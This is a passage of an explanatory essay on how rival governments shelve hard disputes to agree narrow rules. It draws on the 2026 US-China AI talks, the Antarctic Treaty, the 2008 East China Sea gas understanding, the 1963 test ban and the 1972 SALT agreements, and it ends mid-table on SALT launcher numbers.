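# Summit diplomacy on AI: agreeing narrow rules while shelving the hardest disputes

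## How rivals shelve a dispute in order to agree on something else

Summit diplomacy on artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort of national leaders, above all those of the United States and China, to settle rules for the technology in direct meetings. By late 2026 it had produced a narrow bargain. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The bargain did not cover American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, which the two governments continued to dispute. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had said days earlier that the limits would be left out, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted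 that Beijing had wanted those controls reopened more consistently than anything else. Governments had tried many such arrangements before AI, and whether they can produce rules that hold is an old question.

### Tracks, shelving and linkage

A track is a standing series of talks between governments on one defined subject, with its own officials and agenda. Two governments can run many at once. The results that Xinhua listed in September 2026 include a Board of Trade, police cooperation against drugs and the AI dialogue, each staffed by different people. Many tracks produce only talk. A rule-based track produces stated obligations or procedures, precise enough that an outsider could tell whether a government kept them. These include a duty to announce missile launches a day ahead, but not a promise to show restraint, which is too vague to check.

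Shelving means agreeing to leave a dispute unresolved, and outside the talks, so that the parties can settle something else. It differs from compromise because nobody gives up a position, and from neglect because both sides know what they have left out. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave an official version of this approach in November 2026, saying that the United States and China would keep competing over AI but had to work together on its risks (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

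Linkage, the opposite of shelving a dispute, means making agreement on one subject depend on concessions on another. Around 1970 the Nixon administration wanted Japan to limit its textile exports, and Japan wanted the United States to return Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. Washington linked the two issues and got its textile agreement.

A shelved dispute can still harm the track in two ways. One is spillover, in which a crisis over the dispute stops the talks, even though they concern something else. The other is displacement, in which activity outside the agreement grows until the agreed limit matters little. Spillover is more visible because officials cancel meetings and newspapers report it. Displacement can go on for years while everyone keeps the agreement.

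### When adding an issue helps, and when removing one does

Economists and students of negotiation began to treat linkage formally in the late 1970s. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that in most of the well-known linkages of their day, a country with a dominant position or a veto in one area tried to extend that power to others. They drew another rationale for linkage from the economic theory of exchange. Two countries can trade concessions across issues much as two people trade goods, and both can gain if each gives ground where it cares less.

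In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) widened this into a general account of what happens when negotiators change the issues or parties partway through a negotiation. His central concept is the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding or removing an issue can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy this zone. It can also give a one-sided gain to whoever has the power to force the change.

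An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose two countries, A and B, each assign a value to every outcome, with no agreement counting as zero, and that these values add up.

| What is on the table | Gain to A | Gain to B |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing rule alone | +6 | −2 |
| Customs rule alone | −1 | +5 |
| Fishing and customs rules together | +5 | +3 |
| Accident-warning rule alone | +2 | +2 |
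| Warning rule, plus a border on A's terms | +5 | −6 |
| Warning rule, plus a border on B's terms | −6 | +5 |

Country B refuses the fishing rule by itself and country A refuses the customs rule by itself, but they accept the two together because each cares most about a different issue. The warning rule doesn't need to be paired with another, since both countries gain from it. Adding the border dispute would prevent a deal, because neither way of settling the border leaves both countries with a net gain. If they leave the border out, they can still agree on the warning rule.

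The largest real-world test of adding issues to a negotiation was the United Nations conference on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits, coastal states wanted wide economic zones, and poorer countries wanted a share in deep seabed mining. Sebenius's *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* shows how linking issues that were intractable one by one can create a zone of agreement. It also covers the abrupt American rejection of the result. The Reagan administration liked the navigation rules but stayed out of the whole treaty because it objected to the seabed part. Any package carries this risk, since a government that cannot accept one part has to refuse all of it.

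Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (2004) models a related drawback of linking issues. Before talks begin, countries vote on whether to link a public good, such as a clean environment, to an ordinary economic matter. Each country is tempted to let others provide the public good. Linking may lead more countries to cooperate on the public good but fewer to cooperate on the economic matter, so a country may have good reason to vote against it. Sebenius adds practical difficulties, including unintended complexity, the burden of bargaining and the amount each side needs to know.

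Governments sometimes discuss the border, fail to agree, and sign the warning rule anyway, so removing the border from the talks is not always necessary. But a government may refuse to sign the rule in the hope of winning a concession on the border. Or it may fear that signing anything will look like giving way. The table leaves this out because it treats the two subjects as separate, which they seldom are.

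Let *g* be what a government gains from the narrow rule, and *s* the change that signing makes to its prospects in the shelved dispute, including any leverage it gives up. The government signs only if *g* + *s* is above zero. If *g* is 2 and *s* is −3, it refuses, even though it would gain from the rule itself. Shelving a dispute therefore depends on drafting as well as goodwill, because the negotiators have to find wording that keeps *s* close to zero for every government.

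Rivals cannot always shelve a dispute, and doing so favors the side that is content with how it stands. A government that wants change, as China's does on AI chips, loses leverage when it agrees to talk about something else, and may reasonably prefer to link the two issues.

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor whose 1964 essay "Fractionating Conflict" is among the works that Sebenius cites, recommended dividing large conflicts into small issues and settling what one can. Practitioners still give the same advice. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the US and Chinese governments might want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. He put AI among the contentious subjects, along with chip controls, which suggests that AI talks may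 also need to be divided into smaller issues before any part of them is easy to settle.

### Seeking common ground while shelving differences

Chinese diplomats had a phrase for this before the theorists did, *qiutong cunyi*, which means seeking common ground while keeping, or reserving, differences. Premier Zhou Enlai made it famous in April 1955 at a meeting of 29 Asian and African governments in Bandung, Indonesia. Several of the governments were allies of the United States, and some of their delegates used the meeting to attack communism. Zhou handed out his prepared speech on paper and gave a short reply instead. He said that his delegation had come to look for common ground, not to create divergence, and that he would not press the conference on ideology or on China's exclusion from the United Nations.

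The Shanghai Communiqué, issued in February 1972 at the end of President Nixon's visit to China, openly recorded the two governments' disagreements alongside their agreements. Each government stated its own views on Vietnam, Korea and Taiwan in separate paragraphs, and the joint passages covered only what both could sign.

In October 1978 Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, proposed shelving a territorial dispute. Reporters in Tokyo had asked him about the uninhabited islands that Japan administers as the Senkaku and China claims as the Diaoyu. He answered that the matter could wait ten years or so, and that a later generation would be wiser. This approach developed into the maritime formula of setting aside disputes and pursuing joint development. The formula is less even-handed than it sounds, because its first element, in the Chinese foreign ministry's own exposition,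 is that sovereignty over the territory in question belongs to China. The Japanese government denies that it ever agreed to shelve anything, and holds that there is no territorial dispute over the islands. Governments can disagree later about whether they shelved a dispute, which is a good reason to put such an agreement in writing.

In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, published in the state-run *Beijing Review* just after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xiao (2026) calls on both countries to seek common ground on AI while shelving differences. Xiao, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wants a ban on joining nuclear weapons to autonomous systems and a channel for managing the risks of unmanned craft. For civilian AI, he suggests joint work on risk classification, safety assessment, the labelling of AI-made content and the protection of minors.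 He does not discuss the differences, and the article contains nothing on chip export controls.

### Antarctica, 1959: a frozen dispute

In the 1950s seven governments claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and the dispute led to confrontations in the territory itself. In 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of British personnel who had come to rebuild a station. A year later the British pulled down Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but reserved the right to make their own.

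During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme, twelve countries ran stations in Antarctica on the informal understanding that scientific work would not affect anyone's territorial claim. In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other eleven to turn this understanding into a treaty. The twelve signed it on 1 December 1959, after more than a year of preparatory talks in Washington.

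Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty shelves the dispute over territorial claims. A government that signs does not give up its claim, or any basis it may have for one, and does not have to recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nothing anyone does in Antarctica can support or weaken a claim, and no party may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

Once they had set aside the sovereignty dispute, the negotiators could write strict rules about conduct. Article I allows the parties to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. The parties may still send soldiers and military equipment to support research. Countries whose navies supplied their stations would have struggled without this exception. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste in Antarctica. Argentina pressed for this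 ban, with support from other southern hemisphere countries, while Washington wanted to keep open the option of peaceful nuclear explosions.

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets parties check that others are keeping the agreement. Each of the original signatories may name observers, who have complete freedom of access to every part of Antarctica at any time. They may inspect all stations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft at the points where these load or unload. Parties must also give advance notice of their expeditions and of any military personnel they plan to send. Observers do not need permission from whichever country claims the territory, so inspections can take place without any ruling on sovereignty. Under Article VIII, observers are subject only to the law of their own country. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964. The Soviet government would not let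 foreign inspectors move freely through its own territory, but it could accept them in Antarctica, where it had little to hide.

Claimants gave up little by freezing their claims. The claims earned nothing, since no one lived there permanently and no one could get minerals out from under the ice, and a claimant could still print its sector on maps and stamps. The freeze also saved money. Until 1959 each claimant had to worry that a rival's new hut would strengthen the rival's title, and had to build huts in reply. Once new activity no longer affected title, a government could have fewer stations than its rivals without weakening its legal position. Waiting therefore did almost no harm to anyone (in the terms used above, *s* was close to zero), including the two superpowers, whose unstated claims stayed as strong or weak as they had been.

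The twelve signatories seem to have closed off a competition while doing so still required little sacrifice. It is partly true that they renounced only things they had no wish to do, but in 1946–47 the US Navy had sent thirteen ships and more than 4,000 men to Antarctica, partly to train for war in polar conditions, and the southern countries took the chance of nuclear testing near them seriously.

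### The East China Sea, 2008: an understanding that nobody carried out

Japan and China have never agreed on a sea boundary in the East China Sea. Japan wants a median line, halfway between the two coasts. China holds that its continental shelf extends to the Okinawa Trough, a deep trench much nearer to Japan's islands. Both countries claim the wide area between the two lines. The dispute became urgent when Chinese companies began developing a gas field, called Chunxiao in Chinese and Shirakaba in Japanese, a few kilometres on the Chinese side of the median line. Japanese officials feared that the wells would draw gas from under the Japanese side.

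The leaders of Japan and China pushed the talks forward. In April 2007 Prime Ministers Abe Shinzo and Wen Jiabao told their officials to report a plan for joint development by that autumn, but the officials missed the deadline. President Hu Jintao visited Tokyo in May 2008, the first Chinese president to do so in ten years, and on 18 June the two governments announced an understanding.

The agreement between Japan and China had three parts. The two countries would cooperate until they settled a boundary, without prejudice to either's legal position. They would jointly develop a block of seabed straddling the median line in the northern East China Sea, at sites still to be chosen. Japanese companies could also take a share in the Chunxiao gas field under the Chinese law on foreign participation in offshore oil and gas. The two governments shelved the boundary dispute. They did not mention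 the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, and the joint block lay well away from them.

Almost everything still required another agreement. The joint block needed a treaty and Chunxiao needed an exchange of notes, and the announcement set no deadline for either. Its wording on Chunxiao also let each government describe the deal differently at home. Tokyo could tell the public that Japan had won a share of the field. Beijing, criticized at home for making a concession, could answer that a foreign company that invests under Chinese law accepts that the field is China's. For two years Japanese officials asked for treaty talks, and Chinese officials said it was too early.

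The first round of treaty talks took place in Tokyo in July 2010. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the islands, and Japan arrested its captain. Four days later China postponed the second round, which was due that month. Japan released the captain before the end of September, but the talks did not resume, and Japan's foreign ministry was still asking for them fifteen years later.

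This is a clear case of spillover, since the boat collision had nothing to do with gas. However, the collision was not the only cause.

China had little reason to hurry. Its companies could drill on their own side of the median line with or without a treaty, and the understanding did not require them to stop. By July 2015 the Japanese government had published photographs of sixteen Chinese structures there, twelve of them built since June 2013. The 2008 text had a clause to protect legal positions, as the Antarctic Treaty does, but it lacked that treaty's rule that activity cannot support a claim and no new claims can be made. Each new platform improved China's position in practice, and Japan lost something with every year that passed without a treaty.

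### Six questions for every later case

The two examples suggest what to ask of any agreement that rivals reach by shelving a dispute.

1. Is the rule precise enough to be broken? A military base in Antarctica would be a plain breach. Nobody could breach the 2008 understanding by failing to sign a treaty for which it set no date. Vagueness has its uses at a summit: Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, describes the May 2026 meeting as having produced "a mutually useful ambiguity", with each government meaning something different by stability. But an ambiguity both sides find useful gives neither of them a standard to hold the other to.

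2. Can each side check the rule without opening what the parties shelved? In Antarctica an inspector can look inside a station and leave the question of whose land it stands on alone. Checking is not always the obstacle, though. Japan could photograph every platform in the East China Sea from the air, and it made no difference.

3. Did the agreement survive a crisis over the shelved matter? One that never met a crisis has not passed this test. Argentina and Britain fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, just north of the treaty area, and their diplomats went on attending Antarctic meetings. Japan and China lost their gas talks to a single collision.

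4. Was there displacement? This calls for a look at what the parties did outside the agreement, in the years after it, as well as at whether they kept its terms. Sometimes they bring the growing activity inside. When fishing for krill and interest in minerals grew around Antarctica, the treaty parties wrote new rules for both.

5. Did it lead to a further agreement? The Antarctic parties went on to a convention on seals in 1972, one on marine life in 1980 and a protocol in 1991 that bans mining. A sequel is good evidence that the parties found the earlier rule worth having. It is weaker evidence that the earlier rule caused the later one, because the same easing of relations may lie behind both.

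6. What did the leaders' meeting itself add? It may give officials a mandate or a deadline, or the political cover to sign something unpopular. Hu's visit to Tokyo seems to have supplied enough cover for an announcement and not enough for a treaty. The Antarctic Treaty came out of long talks among diplomats, with no summit, so a meeting of leaders is not a necessary ingredient.

### The AI disputes that negotiators usually shelve

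Four quarrels tend to stay outside when American and Chinese officials look for something on AI that they can agree about.

- Chip controls are US limits on the sale to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools that make them. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened them again, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As in the East China Sea, and unlike in Antarctica, the position shifts while the parties wait.
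- Copying by training on outputs, or distillation, means teaching one company's model on the answers of another's, which American developers regard as theft when a rival does it without permission. Asia Times (2026) listed the wider subject of intellectual property among the expected topics of the September summit.
- Open-weight release means publishing a model's trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. The dispute is over who answers for misuse, given that no government can recall a model once copies are in circulation.
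- Military use covers AI in weapons, targeting and command. It is only partly on the shelf, since Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, as AsiaOne reported; which systems each army may build remains open.

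## The 1963 test ban and the underground tests it left out

In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop exploding nuclear devices in the air, under water and in space, but kept the right to explode them underground. The Antarctic negotiators had shelved a dispute over who owned the land and written strict rules for what anyone could do on it, whereas the test ban shelved part of the activity itself. None of the three countries has tested above ground since. They went on to explode about twice as many devices underground as they had exploded everywhere before the treaty.

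### Why a complete ban failed

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 Bravo, an American test in the Pacific, yielded 15 megatons, almost double the prediction. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. In May 1955 the Soviet government proposed an end to testing, and public demand for one grew through the rest of the decade.

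For several years, demands to link a test ban to other disarmament measures held up the talks. The Western governments insisted on measures such as an end to producing nuclear material for weapons, but dropped this condition in January 1959, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tied a ban to general disarmament, a condition he kept until November. Verification remained an obstacle after both sides had dropped their conditions.

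In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that a network of about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) Relying on their report, the American, British and Soviet governments suspended testing that autumn and began to negotiate a treaty.

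Underground explosions were the hard part of monitoring a ban, because a buried bomb and a small earthquake look much the same on a seismograph. In principle, the first movement of the ground distinguishes them. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushes in some directions and pulls in others. With a weak tremor, though, background noise hides this first movement, and somebody would have to visit the site to look for signs of a test.

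Within months American analysts decided that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic. Data from new underground tests seemed to show that far more earthquakes resembled explosions than anyone had thought. But the analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and their work was so secret that the error went uncorrected for several years. During that time American negotiators used the inflated estimate to argue for more inspections, and the Soviet side correctly disputed it.

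Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, calculated that a country could make a secret test harder to detect by setting off the bomb in a very large cavity, which would shake the surrounding rock much less. In 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told the president that this "decoupling" could make a 100-kiloton test look like one of half a kiloton. To be sure of catching signals that small, inspectors would have had to visit the sites of about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year. But the cavity would have been hard to dig, since even a 10-kiloton test needed about a million cubic metres. Decoupling remains a concern. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported that American scientists set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in 2026 to learn how to spot muffled tests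 of the kind that China is alleged to conduct.

### Twenty inspections or three

The dispute came down to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

| Date | American and British figure | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7, with private readiness to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |
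| 15 July 1963 | no figure | none |

American officials originally wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the roughly 100 unidentified tremors they expected above the size they thought they could monitor. If the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among those 100 tremors and inspectors had chosen their sites at random, 20 visits would have had a 68 percent chance of reaching at least one test, seven visits 31 percent, and three visits 14 percent. Intelligence about where to look would have improved these odds. But an inspector who reached the right district might still have found nothing, and in 1959 one American scientific adviser described the chance of a successful inspection as very small.

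By 1962 better research had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Americans had thought, so fewer inspections could cover the same share of them. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that he had reduced his request from 12–20 inspections to 8–10 and had hoped for an equivalent Soviet move. Khrushchev thought he had already made one. He believed that an American negotiator had privately offered two to four inspections, which the negotiator denied, so he felt that Washington had gone back on its word just after he had agreed to its terms.

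The gap between three and five inspections was small, but the two sides also disagreed about the area an inspector could search, who would serve on the teams, and what sort of tremor would justify a visit. A dispute about Soviet secrecy underlay these disagreements. Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev called the inspectors spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". If he was right, even an inspector with no interest in spying could have hurt him by seeing that weakness.

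Crises over other matters twice set the talks back. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, with a moratorium on the small ones. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. In September 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later. The four nuclear powers, which by then included France, carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the encyclopedia article *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

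### Taking out the part that needed inspectors

Leaving out underground tests offered a way around the dispute over inspections, because inspectors were needed only to determine whether a tremor had been an underground bomb. A test in the air throws up radioactive debris, which winds carry across borders, where another country's aircraft can collect it. It also sends out a pressure wave. When the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961, American acoustic sensors detected the first explosion almost immediately. Sound from an underwater test travels great distances through the sea, and satellites can detect the radiation from a test in space. The United States launched its first pair of these satellites in October 1963.

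Because the treaty left out underground tests, each government could monitor the other's compliance from outside with its own equipment. Inspectors did not have to enter the Soviet Union, and the two sides did not have to agree on how many inspections to allow each year.

Limited test bans had been proposed several times before 1963. John McCone, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged a ban on atmospheric tests alone in January 1959. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles turned him down because he thought the world would blame Washington for giving up on a full ban. Eisenhower offered a version that April anyway, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered others in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev refused each time. In November 1961 the Soviets proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, with a moratorium on underground tests and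 no inspection. The Western governments would not accept this.

Khrushchev publicly changed his mind on 2 July 1963, in a speech in East Berlin. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened both governments, and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy on 10 June had pleased him. His quarrel with China probably mattered as well. China was preparing its first nuclear test, and W. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy to Moscow, believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing as the government that refused to cooperate.

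Leaving out underground tests brought *s*, as defined earlier, close to zero for both sides. Khrushchev kept his secrecy, and American weapons laboratories could continue testing underground. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had noted in 1962 that they could do so without having to worry about Soviet cheating.

### Ten days in Moscow

The treaty was reached without a leaders' meeting. Macmillan would have liked one, but after lunch with him on 12 July, Harriman (1963) reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* that Macmillan saw the disadvantage of delay and agreed that the envoys should conclude a test ban themselves if they could keep it "untied to other issues".

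Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev three days later. Harriman recorded in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev began by withdrawing even the two or three inspections he had once offered. When Harriman assured him that the inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev compared them to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman did not argue for long, since his instructions let him settle for a ban in three environments if he could not get a complete one.

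Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. This would have brought the division of Germany, and the West German government's objections, into the talks. Harriman said he would have to consult America's allies, and the Soviet side eventually agreed that the test ban did not depend on the pact. Other points were easier to trade. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Soviet negotiators accepted one that let a country withdraw. The envoys initialled the text on 25 July, ten days after the talks began. The foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

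Article I of the treaty forbids each party to set off a nuclear device for any purpose, military or peaceful, in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, or to help anyone else do so. It allows underground explosions unless they send radioactive debris outside the country's own territory. Amendments under Article II require the consent of all three original parties. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty provides for no inspectors and no organisation to run it. The preamble commits the parties to keep negotiating for an end to all tests "for all time".

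### Tests and fallout before and after

Tallies of nuclear tests differ slightly, mainly in how they count safety trials and joint British-American explosions, so the larger figures here are rounded. The figures separate tests before and after 5 August 1963, the day the treaty was signed.

| Country | Above ground, before | Above ground, after | Underground, before | Underground, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
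| United States | 215 | 0 | over 100 | about 700 |
| Soviet Union | 220 | 0 | 2 | about 495 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 4 | 156 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |

"Above ground" here includes tests under water and in space. The treaty succeeded in reducing the fallout that had alarmed the public. United Nations scientists estimate that the average person's yearly radiation dose from test fallout peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisievert, about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and fell to about 0.005 millisievert by 2000. How much harm the treaty prevented is uncertain, but Burr and Montford cite a tentative government estimate that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

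The treaty did almost nothing to slow testing. The 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958 averaged about 38 a year. From 1964 until the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union averaged over 40 underground tests a year. The bombs were generally smaller, because an explosion the size of Bravo could not be contained under the Nevada desert, and each test cost more. The move underground was deliberate. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their support for the treaty conditional on continued testing, and the United States was preparing a series of more powerful underground tests in August 1963, the month the treaty was signed, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

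France and China never signed the treaty. Kennedy hinted at American help with weapons design in the hope of bringing France in, but President de Gaulle turned him down. The Chinese government regarded the treaty as superpower hypocrisy and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974, when Australia and New Zealand were suing it at the International Court of Justice, and China until 1980. Both then tested only underground. India did sign, and its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, did not violate the treaty because it took place underground.

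### The shelved part, from 1974 to 2026

The superpowers first agreed to limit underground tests eleven years after the 1963 ban, when President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It bans underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Most new warheads had smaller yields than that, so weapons designers could accept the limit.

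The argument shifted from whether a tremor was a bomb to how big the bomb had been. American analysts judged the size of Soviet tests partly by what they knew from Nevada, where softer rock absorbs more of the shock. The harder rock at the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, made explosions there look larger than they were. During the Reagan administration the treaty was still "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", as Michael Krepon wrote in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The treaty came into force in December 1990, with a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement. The Soviet government had finally let foreign inspectors in, after a change of leadership that nobody could have foreseen in 1963.

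Six governments, led by Mexico, tried to amend the 1963 treaty to ban all nuclear tests. They gathered enough support to force a conference in January 1991. The United States, whose consent Article II required, said it would block the amendment.

The end of the Cold War did more than the amendment to advance a complete ban. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. In November 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously called for negotiations on a complete ban, and talks opened in Geneva the following January (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). The talks ended in August 1996 without consensus, so supporters took the treaty text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote on 10 September.

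The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions everywhere. It has never come into force because all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear technology must ratify it, and nine are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Support is close to universal elsewhere. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), a notice from the CTBTO, the organisation that prepares for the treaty's entry into force.

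That organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors, and outsiders can now detect underground tests above one kiloton with high probability. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but no government can request one until the treaty is in force. Until then, restraint is voluntary. Only North Korea has tested this century, most recently in 2017. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered testing to resume and accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Eleven months later the United States had not tested, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

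### A first step, or a release of pressure?

Harriman presented the partial ban to Khrushchev as a first step toward a complete one. The preamble also treats a complete ban as the goal, and two more treaties followed. The State Department, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concedes that the 1963 treaty had little practical effect on weapons development but calls it an important precedent. That precedent influenced even France and China, which had rejected the rule but eventually followed it.

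The full test ban came in 1996, thirty-three years after the partial one. In between, the Soviet Union got new leadership, the Cold War ended and seismology improved greatly. Each of these changes explains the 1996 treaty more directly than the 1963 treaty does. In 1991, a party to the 1963 treaty blocked other governments' attempt to use it to reach a full ban.

The competing explanation is that people had marched against fallout and lost interest in underground testing once the fallout was gone. Khrushchev came close to saying this at the time when he told Harriman that the ban would only satisfy the public that nobody was contaminating the air any further, and that the arms race would go on. Later events in Kazakhstan also support this explanation. Underground testing continued there for a quarter of a century after the treaty, but a mass protest movement formed only in 1989, within weeks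 of a February leak of radioactive gas from the tests. The site closed in 1991.

The partial ban did not necessarily prevent a full one in 1963. By that July, Khrushchev was offering no inspections, and a treaty without them would have needed two-thirds of the US Senate to vote against the advice of the Joint Chiefs. Five years of strong public pressure had not resolved the disagreement over inspections. Not all of that pressure was for a complete ban. In May, 34 senators had asked for a partial one, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a poll reported in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) found that public support for the pact was cautious.

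The partial ban probably delayed a complete one in the later 1960s, though nobody can say by how long. Detection was improving, and without the partial ban a frightened public might have pushed governments to use it to police a complete ban. But the partial ban also spared people decades of fallout, and a campaigner in 1963 could reasonably have accepted it even knowing what would follow.

### The six questions

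1. Is the rule precise enough to be broken? Yes, for tests above ground. The clause on debris is looser, and both superpowers let some escape from underground tests. They exchanged complaints about it and stayed in the treaty.

2. Can each side check it without opening what the parties shelved? Yes, and the negotiators drew the line where they did for this reason.

3. Did it survive a crisis over the shelved matter? It did. In the 1980s Washington accused Moscow of cheating on the size of underground tests, and neither went back to testing in the air. The moratorium of 1958, which was only a set of public statements, had not survived Berlin.

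4. Was there displacement? Yes, on a very large scale, and continued underground testing was part of the price of ratification in Washington.

5. Did it lead to a further agreement? Two followed, after 11 and 33 years. The first took 16 years to come into force and the second is still waiting.

6. What did the leaders' meeting add? There was none. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev prepared the ground by letter, in the same summer that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline, and gave their negotiators authority to finish the job. The one summit that was supposed to settle the test ban, in Paris in 1960, fell apart over a spy plane.

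## Missile treaties from 1972 to 1987 and the weapons left outside them

The test ban limited the superpowers' nuclear explosions but not the number of missiles they could build. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first agreements to limit missiles, but these did not cover the technology that lets one missile strike several targets. In 1987 President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, after Gorbachev had agreed to put off the dispute over American missile defence. Leaving out missile defence did the 1987 treaty almost no harm, but the 1972 freeze on missiles lost most of its value within a decade because it allowed missiles that could strike several targets.

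### What Nixon and Brezhnev signed

The main business of the 1972 Moscow summit was the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), though it also produced agreements on space and on incidents at sea. The leaders signed a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles and a treaty of unlimited duration on missile defences, which together make up SALT I.

The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles. Its first two articles, printed in *SALT I* (1972), barred both countries from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972 and from converting launchers for light missiles to hold heavy ones.

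| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missiles, ceiling | 710 | 950 |

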